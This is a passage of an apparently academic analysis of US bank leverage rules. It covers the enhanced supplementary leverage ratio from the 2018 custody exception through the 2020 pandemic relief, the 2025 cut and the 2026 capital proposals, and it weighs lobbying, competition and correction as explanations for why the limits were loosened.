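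Deciding who qualified was difficult because JP Morgan and Citigroup also run very large custody businesses. Under the agencies' *Regulatory Capital Rule* (Federal Register, 2020), a group qualifies if the assets it holds for clients are at least 30 times its own. In the period the agencies studied, the three specialists, Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Northern Trust, always held client assets of at least 52 times their own, and no other group subject to the supplementary leverage ratio held more than 9 times. The agencies set the threshold about halfway between these figures.

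The agencies also had clear guidance from the Senate floor, where Bob Corker, a Republican, had called the provision "very narrowly tailored", and Democrats Mark Warner and Heidi Heitkamp had each said that it covered only three institutions. One comment letter proposed a test based on income instead. The agencies rejected it because it would have added paperwork and probably picked the same three banks.

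### The proposal of April 2018

While Congress was finishing that law, the Federal Reserve and the OCC tried to loosen the eSLR for all eight groups. Each group already faced a risk-based surcharge that grew with its importance to the financial system, and the agencies proposed replacing the fixed 2 percent leverage buffer with half of that surcharge. In the Federal Reserve's (2018) example, a group with a 2 percent surcharge would have to keep its leverage ratio above 4 percent instead of 5 percent. A group with a 3.5 percent surcharge would have to stay above 4.75 percent. The 6 percent standard for bank subsidiaries would fall in the same way.

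In the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2018), the two agencies accepted much of what the industry had said in 2013. Banks had complained that the eSLR had become generally binding, and the agencies agreed that it might discourage repo lending and other safe business. They said they did not intend to materially change total capital in the banking system.

By their own estimates that was true of the holding companies, whose requirement would fall by about $400 million in all, but the requirement for the groups' main bank subsidiaries would fall by about $121 billion. A parent could not have paid much of that capital out to shareholders, since its own requirement would hardly have changed, but it could have moved the capital from the insured bank to another subsidiary, such as the broker-dealer. Investment banks had gained a similar freedom in 2004, when smaller haircuts let them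 take capital out of the broker-dealer.

The FDIC, which pays depositors when a bank fails, did not join the proposal (Covington 2018). Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against it. The two agencies never adopted it, and the 5 and 6 percent standards were still in force when the pandemic began.

### March 2020

Investors normally buy Treasury bonds when they are frightened, and they did so in the first days of March 2020, but after March 9 they began to sell. Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020 and the Response of the Federal Reserve* (2021), traced the selling mainly to mutual funds, foreign governments and hedge funds that needed cash. The yield on ten-year Treasuries rose by 0.64 percentage points in nine days, a loss of roughly 6 percent for holders.

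In this market a seller usually sells to a dealer, which holds the bond until it finds a buyer. Most of the large dealers belong to groups covered by the eSLR. Each bond a dealer bought added to its group's exposure, even if the dealer had hedged against a price change. Hedge funds that bought Treasuries with borrowed money also relied on dealers for repo loans, which add to exposure too.

The Federal Reserve responded by buying about $1 trillion of Treasuries by the end of the month. Vissing-Jorgensen credits these purchases with bringing yields back down, but they also enlarged banks' balance sheets. When the Federal Reserve buys a $100 bond from a mutual fund, it adds $100 to the reserves of the fund's bank, and the bank adds $100 to the fund's deposit account. The bank's exposure rises by $100, although it did not seek the reserves and takes no risk on them, and at 6 percent it needs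 $6 more capital. If all of the $1 trillion had ended up at banks subject to that standard, they would have needed $60 billion more capital.

### Two sets of terms

On April 1, 2020, the day the custody banks' exception took effect, the Federal Reserve let every large holding company leave Treasuries and reserves out of its SLR for a year. The Federal Reserve (2020) said it wanted to ease strains in the Treasury market and help banks lend to households and businesses. The same relief for bank subsidiaries required action by all three agencies and came six weeks later, with a condition.

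| | Holding companies | Bank subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | April 1, 2020, by the Federal Reserve | May 15, 2020, by the three agencies |
| Assets left out | Treasuries and reserves | Treasuries and reserves |
| How it applied | Automatically | Only if the bank chose it |
| Condition | None | Regulator had to approve dividends to the parent |
| Expiry | March 31, 2021 | March 31, 2021 |

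Suppose a group has exposure of 3,000, including 300 of Treasuries and 400 of reserves. At 5 percent it needs 150 of capital. Without those assets its exposure is 2,300 and it needs 115. The holding company could use the other 35 as it liked, subject to its risk-based requirement. A bank subsidiary that took the relief could not freely send the capital to its parent, so the capital stayed available to protect depositors and support lending. Several of the largest banks, including JP Morgan's, declined the relief.

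The relief came two weeks after the worst of the selling and had less effect than its scope suggests. The Federal Reserve estimated that it would lower the holding companies' total Tier 1 requirements by only about 2 percent, presumably because other requirements were stricter for most of them. It covered Treasuries that a group owned but not repo loans secured by Treasuries, so a dealer's lending to hedge funds still counted in full in the ratio.

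### The lapse

By early 2021 the emergency in the Treasury market was over, but the Federal Reserve was still buying bonds and reserves were still growing. The industry wanted the relief extended. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, called extension "Essential" in the title of an article, as listed by the trade site Finadium. JP Morgan's finance chief, Jennifer Piepszak, had told analysts in January that without an extension the bank might have to raise more capital or discourage deposits.

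Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown urged the agencies to refuse the request in a letter sent some weeks before the deadline. Brown had just become chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. They described the request as an attempt to weaken one of the main reforms that followed the financial crisis. They argued that banks short of room under the ratio could pay out less to their shareholders.

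Two days before the announcement, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell declined to answer a reporter's question about the ratio, according to regreport.info's *Agencies to allow temporary change to SLR to expire* (2021). On March 19 the agencies said that both sets of relief would end on schedule. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Allow Temporary SLR Change to Expire* (2021), from the bankers' association, reported the decision without objecting to it and attributed it to the end of the acute phase of the pandemic.

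The Federal Reserve (2021) accepted that growth in reserves and government debt might require changes to the ratio's "design and calibration", and said it would "shortly" ask for public comment on several options. It added that no change should erode the overall strength of capital requirements. The agencies did not publish a proposal to recalibrate the eSLR until July 2025.

The end date had a lot to do with the outcome. In 2021 the banks needed the Federal Reserve to act by then, over the public objections of the senator who led its oversight committee. Their opponents needed only for it to do nothing, whereas in 2004 the investment banks' opponents would have had to stop the SEC from acting. It also helped the opponents in 2021 that the reason for the relief had gone, which the Federal Reserve acknowledged when it said the Treasury market had stabilized.

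Dealers seem to have prepared for the deadline. In the two weeks to March 10, the primary dealers, which trade directly with the Federal Reserve, sold $80.8 billion of Treasuries and cut their holdings to the lowest level since October 2018, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Finadium. But bond prices were also falling quickly that winter, which was reason enough to sell. The market kept functioning when the relief ended, and ten-year yields fell over the next three months.

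Cash did leave the banks. Money market funds can deposit cash overnight with the Federal Reserve through its reverse repo facility. They had almost nothing there in mid-March 2021 and nearly $1 trillion by the end of June. Some of the increase probably came from banks discouraging deposits to stay within the ratio. A shortage of Treasury bills, the funds' usual investment, also contributed, and in June the Federal Reserve raised the rate it paid on the facility.

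### Did the ratio hold back Treasury dealing?

Evidence from before the pandemic suggests that the SLR changed how dealers used the repo market. In *Do Higher Capital Standards Always Reduce Bank Risk?* (2018), Meraj Allahrakha, Jill Cetina and Benjamin Munyan compared dealers owned by bank holding companies with other dealers. As the banks had predicted in 2013, the bank-owned dealers borrowed less through repos after regulators introduced the ratio, and a larger share of that borrowing was against collateral with volatile prices.

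The best-known study of March 2020, *Treasury Inconvenience Yields During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2022) by Zhiguo He, Stefan Nagel and Zhaogang Song, models dealers who pay a cost for every dollar of balance sheet they use, as they would under a binding leverage ratio. The agencies cited it when they cut the eSLR, in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025). If investors suddenly sell Treasuries, dealers in the model demand a discount to buy them and charge more for repo loans than they pay for their own repo borrowing, and both happened in March 2020. In the 2008 crisis, before the SLR existed, Treasuries had instead become more expensive relative to comparable interest-rate contracts. This contrast fits the idea that the SLR did damage, but the model assumes the balance-sheet cost without testing whether the SLR caused it, and a dealer's internal limit on the size of its balance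 sheet would produce the same pattern.

In *Dealer Capacity and U.S. Treasury Market Functionality* (2023), Darrell Duffie, Michael Fleming, Frank Keane and colleagues used data on dealers' positions to measure how expensive it was to trade Treasuries and how close dealers were to the most they had handled in the past. Volatility explained most of the changes in trading costs. But when dealers were near their limits, as in March 2020, trading became much more expensive than volatility alone would predict. So dealer capacity hardly affects trading costs except in rare episodes. The study does not identify which constraint sets that capacity.

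The relief began while the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on an enormous scale, so a calmer market afterward doesn't show that the relief worked. Researchers have to compare banks that it helped more with banks that it helped less. *Bank Credit Provision and Leverage Constraints* (Naz Koont and Stefan Walz, 2021) made this comparison and found that the banks it helped more went on to lend more to businesses. That supports the second of the Federal Reserve's two aims, and it means that the ratio had been holding back at least some banks. It is weaker evidence on the first aim, calming the Treasury market, because a bank can use the extra room for loans or Treasuries, and loans pay better.

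*The Effect of Primary Dealer Constraints on Intermediation in the Treasury Market* (2024), by Falk Bräuning and Hillary Stein, examines a different kind of limit. It uses confidential data on the risk limits that dealers set for themselves, mostly expressed as value-at-risk. When those limits tightened, dealers held fewer Treasuries and yields rose. The limits constrain dealers most when prices are volatile. A trading desk allowed a value-at-risk of $10 can hold $1,000 of bonds if it might lose 1 percent on them. If volatility doubles, it can hold only $500, and loosening the leverage ratio would not let it hold more.

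## The 2025 cut in the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio and what followed

When the pandemic relief lapsed in March 2021, the Federal Reserve promised a public consultation, which began more than four years later. On June 25, 2025, its board took up a proposal to cut the eSLR. Governor Michael Barr opposed the proposal in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal* (2025). The FDIC's board approved it on June 27, as acting chairman Travis Hill recalled in *Final Rule to Modify the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio* (2025). The agencies published the proposal on July 10, received about 40 comments and adopted a final rule on November 25. Banks could use the new standard from January 1, 2026, and it took effect for all of them on April 1.

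The FDIC's board approved the final rule unanimously, and the Federal Reserve's board approved it 5 to 2, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Regulators Finalize eSLR Recalibration for Big Banks, Effective 2026*. Barr and Lisa Cook dissented.

### The new formula

The eSLR had been the same for the eight largest US banking groups, which regulators call global systemically important banks (GSIBs). It was more than 5 percent for the parent and 6 percent for its bank subsidiaries. The agencies kept the 3 percent minimum that applies to every large bank, but replaced the fixed amount added to it with half of each group's "Method 1" surcharge.

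This surcharge raises a group's risk-based requirement according to the group's importance to the financial system, and the Federal Reserve calculates it in two ways. Method 1 scores a group on its size, links to other financial firms, business across borders, complexity and how hard its services would be to replace. Method 2 swaps the last of these for the group's reliance on short-term wholesale funding (short-term borrowing from sources other than ordinary depositors) and usually gives a higher figure. The risk-based requirement uses the higher of the two results, but the agencies used only Method 1 for the eSLR.

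For a group with a Method 1 surcharge of 2.5 percent, half the surcharge is 1.25 percent, so the parent's requirement falls from 5 percent to 4.25 percent. Each dollar of the parent's Tier 1 capital can now support about $23.50 of exposure, up from $20. The addition for bank subsidiaries can't exceed 1 percent, so the bank's requirement falls from 6 percent to 4 percent, and each dollar of its Tier 1 capital can support $25 of exposure, up from about $16.70.

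| Method 1 surcharge | Parent's requirement (was 5) | Parent's most exposure per 1 of capital (was 20) | Bank's requirement (was 6) | Bank's most exposure per 1 of capital (was 16.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3.5 percent | 28.6 | 3.5 percent | 28.6 |
| 2 percent | 4 percent | 25 | 4 percent | 25 |
| 2.5 percent | 4.25 percent | 23.5 | 4 percent | 25 |

These rows cover the current range of surcharges. The law firm Chapman calculated that the proposal would have produced additions of 0.5 to 1.25 percent, which implies surcharges of 1 to 2.5 percent. The 2014 rule required more of the insured bank than of its parent, and the new rule requires the same or less of the bank as of the parent.

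The penalty for a bank that falls short is also milder. A bank below 6 percent used to lose its "well capitalized" status. Now a bank that drops into its buffer faces the same limits on dividends and bonuses as its parent would. It still needs 3 percent to count as "adequately capitalized".

The Federal Reserve made a matching cut to the long-term debt that the parents must issue. If a GSIB fails, regulators can use this debt to rebuild its capital, so that its creditors, rather than taxpayers, bear the loss. The leverage-based minimum fell from 4.5 percent of exposure to 2.5 percent plus the new addition. A group with a 2.5 percent surcharge and exposure of 1,000 now needs 37.5 of this debt instead of 45.

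### What changed between proposal and final rule

The Federal Reserve (2025) called the final rule "substantially similar" to the proposal. The main change was a cap on the added requirement for bank subsidiaries. Several supporters of the proposal had asked for a cap, for example at 2 percent, so that a growing surcharge could never make the standard stricter than the old one. The agencies rejected a cap for parent companies but set one of 1 percent for their bank subsidiaries, reasoning that a parent's surcharge partly reflects business outside the bank.

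Barr objected that the public never had a chance to comment on the 1 percent cap. The cap had little immediate effect because it takes effect only where the surcharge exceeds 2 percent. It raised the estimated cut in the banks' required capital from $213 billion to $219 billion. It could matter more later if surcharges rise. If a group's surcharge grew to 4 percent, its parent's leverage requirement would return to 5 percent while its bank's stayed at 4 percent.

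The agencies had also asked whether to exclude Treasuries that a group's broker-dealers hold for trading. Many commenters opposed any exclusion, partly because they thought it would lead to requests for others, and the agencies dropped the idea. They estimated that it would have cut the parents' leverage requirement by an average of 25 percent instead of 23.

Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor who voted for the rule, wanted to go further by excluding all Treasuries and reserves from the ratio. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he called the decision a missed opportunity. He argued that liquidity rules already make banks hold these assets, so it was unreasonable to require capital against them, according to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*. The agencies kept to the principle they had defended in 2014,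 that a leverage ratio should treat exposures broadly alike.

Some commenters wanted the new standard in force by January 1, and the agencies let banks adopt it early. The OCC had planned to narrow its definition of the banks covered, though the same banks would be covered today under either definition. The OCC kept the existing definition after one commenter pointed out that it might cover other banks in future.

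### Why the parent saves little and the bank a lot

The agencies estimated in the Federal Register that the rule would reduce the Tier 1 capital required of the eight parent companies by $13 billion, or less than 2 percent, and the amount required of their main bank subsidiaries by $219 billion, or about 28 percent.

The two differ because a lower leverage requirement saves a firm capital only until another requirement becomes the limit. In 2024 the parents' leverage requirement was between 87 and 111 percent of their risk-based requirement, so most of them could save little before the risk-based one became the limit. For the banks the range was 128 to 244 percent. The parents' risk-based requirement is higher because it includes the surcharge and a stress capital buffer, neither of which applies to the banks. The Federal Reserve sizes the buffer by the losses it projects for each group in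 a hypothetical recession.

A hypothetical group with a 2.5 percent surcharge shows the effect. The parent's figures are for the whole group, including the bank.

| | Parent | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000 | 800 |
| Old leverage requirement | 50 | 48 |
| New leverage requirement | 42.5 | 32 |
| Risk-based requirement | 49 | 34 |
| Capital needed before | 50 | 48 |
| Capital needed after | 49 | 34 |

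The bank can now release 14 of capital, but the group can pay out only 1 to shareholders. The other 13 can leave the bank but must stay in the group, for example in the broker-dealer or a foreign subsidiary. The agencies described this as greater flexibility in allocating capital among subsidiaries.

Some of the $219 billion reduction may take time to appear. Banks must also meet a total capital requirement, which they can meet partly with lower-ranking Tier 2 instruments such as subordinated debt. If they issue no more of these, the reduction is $197 billion.

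The 2025 cut was also larger than the one the Federal Reserve and the OCC had proposed and abandoned in 2018, which used the higher of the two surcharge methods. On 2024 data, the older proposal would have lowered the banks' leverage requirement by 23 percent, compared with 37 percent under the new rule.

### The case for a backstop

The agencies mainly wanted a leverage ratio that would seldom bind. By their count, from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 the SLR was the binding Tier 1 requirement an average of 60 percent of the time at seven of the eight parent companies, and 87 percent of the time at the main banks. They exaggerated slightly when they wrote that it currently bound "almost all" of the parents, since by their own figures it bound five of the eight in 2024.

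They described two harms from a binding leverage ratio. The first is a bias toward riskier assets. The old eSLR required 5 cents of capital for each dollar of either a Treasury bond or a loan with a 100 percent risk weight, whereas the risk-based rules require a GSIB to hold an average of 12.3 cents for the loan. The second is that the group cannot grow without new capital, even in the safest assets. The hypothetical parent above, with 50 of capital, had no room left under the old standard. Under the new one it could add about 176 of Treasuries, which carry no risk weight.

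Supporters also argued that conditions had changed since 2014. FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* quoted Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying that the original standard rested on forecasts of reserves and safe assets that had proved far too low. The data are consistent with her account. Treasuries held outside the Federal Reserve grew from $10 trillion in 2014 to $24 trillion in 2024, and Treasuries rose from 3.0 to 6.8 percent of US banks' assets. As these holdings grew, the leverage ratio became binding more often, even though no regulator had tightened it.

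This explains why the two requirements became misaligned, but not which of them should change. One commenter suggested raising the risk-based requirement instead, which would also have made the leverage ratio a backstop. Barr took a similar position and was willing to accept a "much more modest" cut if the agencies also adopted the final part of the Basel III standards, which in the version proposed in 2023 would have raised risk-based requirements. In 2014, the agencies had raised the leverage ratio to match risk-based requirements, which had risen faster.

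### Would it help the Treasury market?

The agencies' second reason was that dealers would have more room to trade Treasuries, especially in a crisis like that of March 2020. Between 2014 and 2024 the primary dealers' Treasury positions grew by 155 percent, slightly faster than the market, and their share of it stayed at about 2.5 percent. One opponent took the growth in dealers' and banks' holdings as proof that the old standard was not constraining anyone. The agencies worried that the dealers' total balance sheets had grown by only 29 percent over the same years, leaving less room for a surge. Steady holdings in normal times are weak evidence about a crisis, which is when earlier research had found dealer capacity to matter most. The agencies also cited Favara, Infante and Rezende (2022), who found that when a GSIB's balance sheet grows unexpectedly, its dealers pull back from the Treasury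 market, and more so where the group has less room under the SLR.

In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), Barr gave three reasons to doubt that the cut would help:

- Most Treasury dealing takes place in the broker-dealer, whereas the rule frees capital mainly in the bank.
- Groups can use the new room for any business with a low risk-based charge, and many such businesses pay more than dealing in Treasuries.
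- If they use it up in normal times, none will be left in a crisis, when the dealers' own value-at-risk limits will hold them back anyway.

The agencies partly answered the first point by noting that banks own Treasuries as investments, lend against them and settle other people's trades, and that a group can move the freed capital to its broker-dealer. On the second, they conceded that the rule doesn't favor any low-risk business over another. On the third, they replied that regulators design capital buffers to be used in times of stress. Buffers are designed that way, but a bank that uses its buffer has to restrict its dividends, and the agencies themselves had thought emergency relief necessary in 2020. Barr's point about value-at-risk limits is harder to answer because the evidence from dealers' internal limits supports it. The extra room probably helps when a dealer is short of balance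 sheet capacity but does little when the dealer is afraid of price swings.

### Capital inside the insured bank

Cook's objection was narrower than Barr's. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025) she wrote that she was sympathetic to the change for parent companies but could not support a 28 percent cut at the insured banks. The agencies argued that the capital would stay within the group and that a parent must act as a "source of strength" for its bank. Cook doubted that a group could always bring capital back from, say, a foreign affiliate, particularly if it was losing money in several places at once.

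Barr added that the agencies had never written the source-of-strength rules that the Dodd-Frank Act requires, and that Silicon Valley Bank's parent had not saved it in 2023. His example is imperfect, because that parent was not a GSIB and did not have to issue the loss-absorbing long-term debt that GSIB parents do. But by Barr's figures, the same rule also reduced the amount of this debt that GSIB parents must have by $132 billion, or 16 percent. He thought the combined changes would make a GSIB's bank more likely to fail, and its failure harder to manage and more expensive for the deposit insurance fund.

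The dissenters and the agencies also disagreed about how far the parents' capital might eventually fall. Barr calculated that the parents' leverage requirement alone had dropped by about $209 billion, and that only the risk-based requirement kept the real reduction to $13 billion. He expected groups to lower that requirement next by reducing their risk-weighted assets relative to their total assets, as he said they had consistently done recently. If the hypothetical parent cut its risk-weighted assets by 10 percent, its risk-based requirement would drop from 49 to 44.1. Under the old standard it would still have needed 50, but under the new one it would need only 44.1, because its leverage requirement is now 42.5.

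The agencies replied that the leverage ratio would remain as a limit and that 2024 data showed no material change in the capital of the groups as a whole. They acknowledged that the effect would vary as stress tests and other inputs changed.

Barr also criticized the choice of Method 1, saying the agencies had picked it only because it allowed a larger cut. They came close to admitting his point when they wrote that its lower figure met their aim of a backstop, but they also chose it because it matches the Basel Committee's leverage standard for GSIBs and what other countries apply. They answered the complaint that a risk score has no place in a leverage ratio by saying that the surcharge measures the harm a group's failure would do to others, not the riskiness of its assets.

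### Since April 2026

On October 1, 2026, six months after the rule took effect, Bowman gave the first public assessment of its results. She said banks were using their expanded capacity to hold more Treasuries (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). The agencies had predicted this increase, but there is only weak evidence that the rule caused it. US banks' Treasury holdings had already grown by 264 percent between 2014 and 2024, about 14 percent a year, under the old standard. To be credited to the rule, an increase would have to outpace that growth or be clearly larger at the eight groups than at other large banks. Larger holdings in a calm market also do not show that banks would buy Treasuries when everyone else is selling.

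No study seems to have measured the rule's effects on payouts or capital yet. Dividends from the banks to their parents will be more revealing than dividends to shareholders, because Cook and Barr worried mainly about capital leaving the insured banks. The banks' public regulatory filings will show those dividends.

Supporters in the Trump administration had argued since early 2025 that a lower eSLR would lead big banks to buy more long-term government debt, particularly ten-year notes, according to GlobeSt's *Big banks secure capital relief on Treasury holdings* (2025). Some commenters suspected that this was the real purpose of the change, but the agencies said their primary aim was not to support Treasury issuance.

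If banks did respond that way, they would take on interest-rate risk, which the risk-based requirement largely does not cover. On average, the eight groups' Treasuries equal 9 percent of their exposure. Suppose a bank with that share holds only ten-year notes paying 4 percent, and market yields rise to 6 percent. The notes lose about 15 percent of their value, or 1.3 percent of exposure, which is a third of the capital a 4 percent standard requires. The real loss would be smaller because banks own many shorter bonds and hedge some of the rest, but the example shows why several commenters wanted the leverage ratio to remain more than a backstop.

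### The 2026 proposals on risk-based capital

The agencies' estimate that parent companies would save only $13 billion depended on the risk-based requirement staying the same. Cook had warned in November that changes to it were coming and that a series of "individually reasonable actions" could add up to a very large reduction. The Federal Reserve had already proposed changes in October 2025 to the stress tests used to set the stress capital buffer, as a Federal Reserve staff memo (2026) noted.

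On March 19, 2026, the agencies issued three further proposals, which Jerome Powell described at a meeting of the Federal Reserve (2026). The first would implement the last parts of Basel III for the largest banks, the second would adjust the charges on traditional lending for most other banks, and the third would change how the Federal Reserve measures the GSIB surcharge. The three proposals replaced the 2023 Basel proposal, according to EY's *US Basel III Proposal*.

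The 2023 plan would have raised capital requirements by about 16 percent for the groups it covered, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9 percent for the GSIBs, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The 2026 version would lower them by 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for the next tier and 7.8 percent for smaller ones, according to Federal Reserve estimates reported in American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. These figures are for common equity Tier 1, the part of Tier 1 that consists of shareholders' money. National Mortgage News reported in the same article that the Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals by 6 to 1. Barr, who again dissented, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise".

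The new proposals reduce required capital by more because the eSLR was cut first. If the hypothetical parent's risk-based requirement falls by 4.8 percent, from 49 to about 46.6, its required capital falls by the same amount. Under the old 5 percent leverage standard, the parent would have needed 50 before and after, so the proposals would not have lowered that figure. Cook was therefore right that the agencies could not fully judge the eSLR rule on its own.

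The combined amounts are still much smaller than Barr's $209 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Banks to make final push on capital rule changes* reports that five trade groups, including the American Bankers Association, wrote in June 2026 that the risk-based, surcharge and stress-test changes together would lower the eight groups' capital by roughly $22 billion, or 2.7 percent. Adding the $13 billion from the eSLR gives about $35 billion, though the two estimates use different definitions of capital and the $22 billion estimate comes from the industry.

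In the same round of comments, the banks also asked for lower capital charges on trading and no charge on unused credit card lines. These lines currently need no capital because a bank can cancel them at any time. Regulators had proposed counting 10 percent of them, since banks may be reluctant to cut off customers in a downturn.

The big banks disagreed about the surcharge. The current Method 2 divides a group's short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets, which favors groups with large loan books. The Federal Reserve proposed to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America objected.

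Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the proposals. In November the Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*. On December 1, Bowman told a House committee that she expected to complete the Basel and surcharge rules shortly but gave no date.

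### Other countries

Opponents of the exclusions had warned of an international "race to the bottom", in which each country loosens its rules to keep up with the others. The agencies argued that their formula would help prevent one because it brought the United States into line with the Basel standard. This is accurate for the parent companies, since 3 percent plus half the surcharge is the Basel formula. Countries already using that formula therefore had no lower American requirement to match. Large US banks had complained since 2013 that they faced a stricter ratio than their foreign rivals, and the 2025 rule removed most of that difference.

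Britain has since moved to loosen its own leverage rules. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees financial stability, said in December 2025, soon after the US decision, that it would review the UK leverage ratio. In 2026 it proposed changes that would "address unintended consequences in the leverage framework", in the words of the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*. The aim was to make it easier for banks to lend and to support core markets under stress, which closely resembles the US reasoning. The committee reaffirmed its system-wide benchmark for Tier 1 capital of about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets and said the changes were consistent with international standards. The timing fits a response to the US cut, but the committee presented the changes as the result of its own review. The EU does not appear to have cut its leverage ratio in response.

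## Lobbying, competition or correction: explanations of why the limits were loosened

The American changes are as hard to interpret as the British review. Each change may have been a response to rivals, an overdue correction or a result of lobbying. But each explanation implies some things that the others don't.

### What each explanation predicts

The influence explanation starts from regulatory capture, an idea that the economist George Stigler brought into modern economics in 1971. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, define capture as regulators acting mainly in the interest of the industry they regulate, which need not involve bribery. Regulators may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry, or may be lenient in return for information they need and only the industry has. They also have reason to err on the lenient side, because a bank will notice and publicize a rule that is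 too strict, while the public probably won't notice one that is too loose.

Banks don't have to spend much to get looser limits. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize far more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. US banks reported spending $1.2 billion on federal lobbying from 1998 to 2016. Citigroup spent $5.47 million in 2016, when its fourth-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Disclosure rules miss many people who lobby, and one estimate that Igan and Lambert cite is that unreported lobbying is about as large as reported lobbying.

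If firms' influence explains a loosening, we would expect the change to follow their requests even where the case for those requests is weak, and to go further than the stated problem required. We would also expect opponents to be absent or easy to ignore.

Under the competition explanation, regulators loosen a limit because they fear that business will move to another country or to a less regulated firm. Agencies within one country can also compete if several supervise banks and a bank can switch to a laxer one, a practice called charter shopping. If this explanation is right, we would expect regulators to cite a rival's looser rule, act soon after the gap between the two rules opens, and stop at about the rival's level.

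If regulators loosened a limit to correct a mistake, we would expect evidence of the limit's harm to come before the change, the change to fit that harm, and people with nothing to gain to support it. We would also expect regulators to tighten rules that turn out to be too loose, as the SEC did in 2010 when it had firms return to standard deductions for illiquid mortgage securities.

### The five episodes

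| Episode | Influence | Competition | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004: own risk models for broker-dealers | Fits. The firms had asked for years, and most late changes went their way. | Fits. Rival banks already used models, and the EU wanted a group supervisor. | Partly fits. Fixed haircuts ignored hedging, but models also replaced the full deduction on securities with no ready market. |
| 2018: custody exception and proposed eSLR cut | Partly fits. Three banks got their exception, but the wider cut failed. | Partly fits. The proposal moved toward the Basel formula but stayed above it. | Fits the custody banks, which cannot easily refuse clients' cash. Weaker for the rest. |
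| 2020: Treasuries and reserves left out | Weak. Several of the largest banks declined the relief for their subsidiaries. | No sign of it. | Fits. The Federal Reserve's own bond purchases were adding to banks' exposure. |
| 2021: relief allowed to lapse | Counts against it. The industry asked for an extension and didn't get one. | Counts against it. Foreign rivals' lower requirements did not save the relief. | Partly fits. The emergency was over, but the promised review of the ratio's design took four years. |
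| 2025: eSLR cut | Fits. The largest banks had wanted a lower standard since 2013. | Partly fits. The new formula matches Basel's, but the gap was eleven years old. | Partly fits. The ratio bound more often as safe assets grew, but regulators could have raised the other requirement instead. |

The record of the 2004 change is not enough to separate the effects of influence and competition. When Henry Paulson told senators that the net capital rule was driving business offshore, he was both describing competition and lobbying. A regulator would have written much the same rule whether it believed him or wanted to please him. The SEC was in a sense also competing, for the role of group supervisor.

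Of the 20 comment letters that the SEC counted, 17 came from firms or industry bodies and none from an investors' group, as Olson would predict.

Influence and correction are just as hard to separate in the custody exception. It helped only three banks, which is what well-aimed lobbying would produce, but those banks also had the best case for relief. The lapse of the temporary relief in 2021 is the clearest refusal in the record. It is evidence against any theory in which large banks always win, but it does not show that their influence is weak in general, because the relief had a set end date, which favored the banks' opponents.

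The agencies loosened the limits in 2025 despite organized opposition. Their final rule in the Federal Register lists advocacy groups, members of Congress, academics and a trade group for community banks among the opponents. The banking industry was divided, because small banks feared that the change would favor the largest ones. Opponents also disputed that a leverage ratio should be a backstop, and wanted it to count as much as the risk-based requirement. One commenter thought the ratio had to bind in some cases to work at all.

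Some proposed a buffer that falls automatically in times of stress. Others expected wider central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between buyers and sellers of Treasuries, to free room on dealers' balance sheets by letting them offset trades. Either might have eased a repeat of March 2020 without permanently loosening the limits. The agencies chose the remedy that the large banks preferred, as one would expect if the banks had influenced them, but officials who sincerely shared the banks' view would have made the same choice.

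None of the three explanations accounts well for the timing. The gap with Basel dated from 2014, and the Federal Reserve had conceded in 2018 and 2021 that the ratio might have defects. But the agencies had new leaders in 2025, after a change of president. As the seller of Treasury bonds, the government also had its own interest in looser limits, though the agencies had denied that serving it was their main aim.

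### Lobbying and what regulators do

Five episodes are too few to measure the influence of lobbying. But federal law has required lobbyists to disclose their clients and fees since 1995, and economists have used these records to study many more decisions.

In a 2014 study summarized by Igan and Lambert, Igan and Prachi Mishra classed 47 financial regulation bills that Congress considered from 1999 to 2006 as either tightening or loosening the rules. None of the tightening bills became law, while 16 percent of the loosening bills did. Igan and Mishra then looked at legislators who changed sides between similar bills, which let them compare each legislator with his or her own earlier position. An increase in lobbying of one standard deviation was associated with a 3.7 percentage point higher chance of switching toward deregulation. Lobbying by someone who had worked for the legislator was associated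 with a 2.5 point higher chance of such a switch.

These effects are modest, and the paper does not claim that lobbying caused them. Lobbyists may know more than legislators and persuade them on the merits. They may also concentrate on legislators who are already wavering.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) found that lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues took more risk. From 2000 to 2007 they made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their mortgage lending faster, and sold a faster-growing share of their loans as securities. In 2008 mortgage delinquencies were higher in areas where these lenders had grown faster. Their shares did unusually badly when Bear Stearns needed rescue and when Lehman collapsed, and unusually well when the government announced the bailout. They were also more likely to be bailed out. But the cause may run the other way,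 because lenders that already plan to take risks gain the most from loose rules and so have the most reason to lobby.

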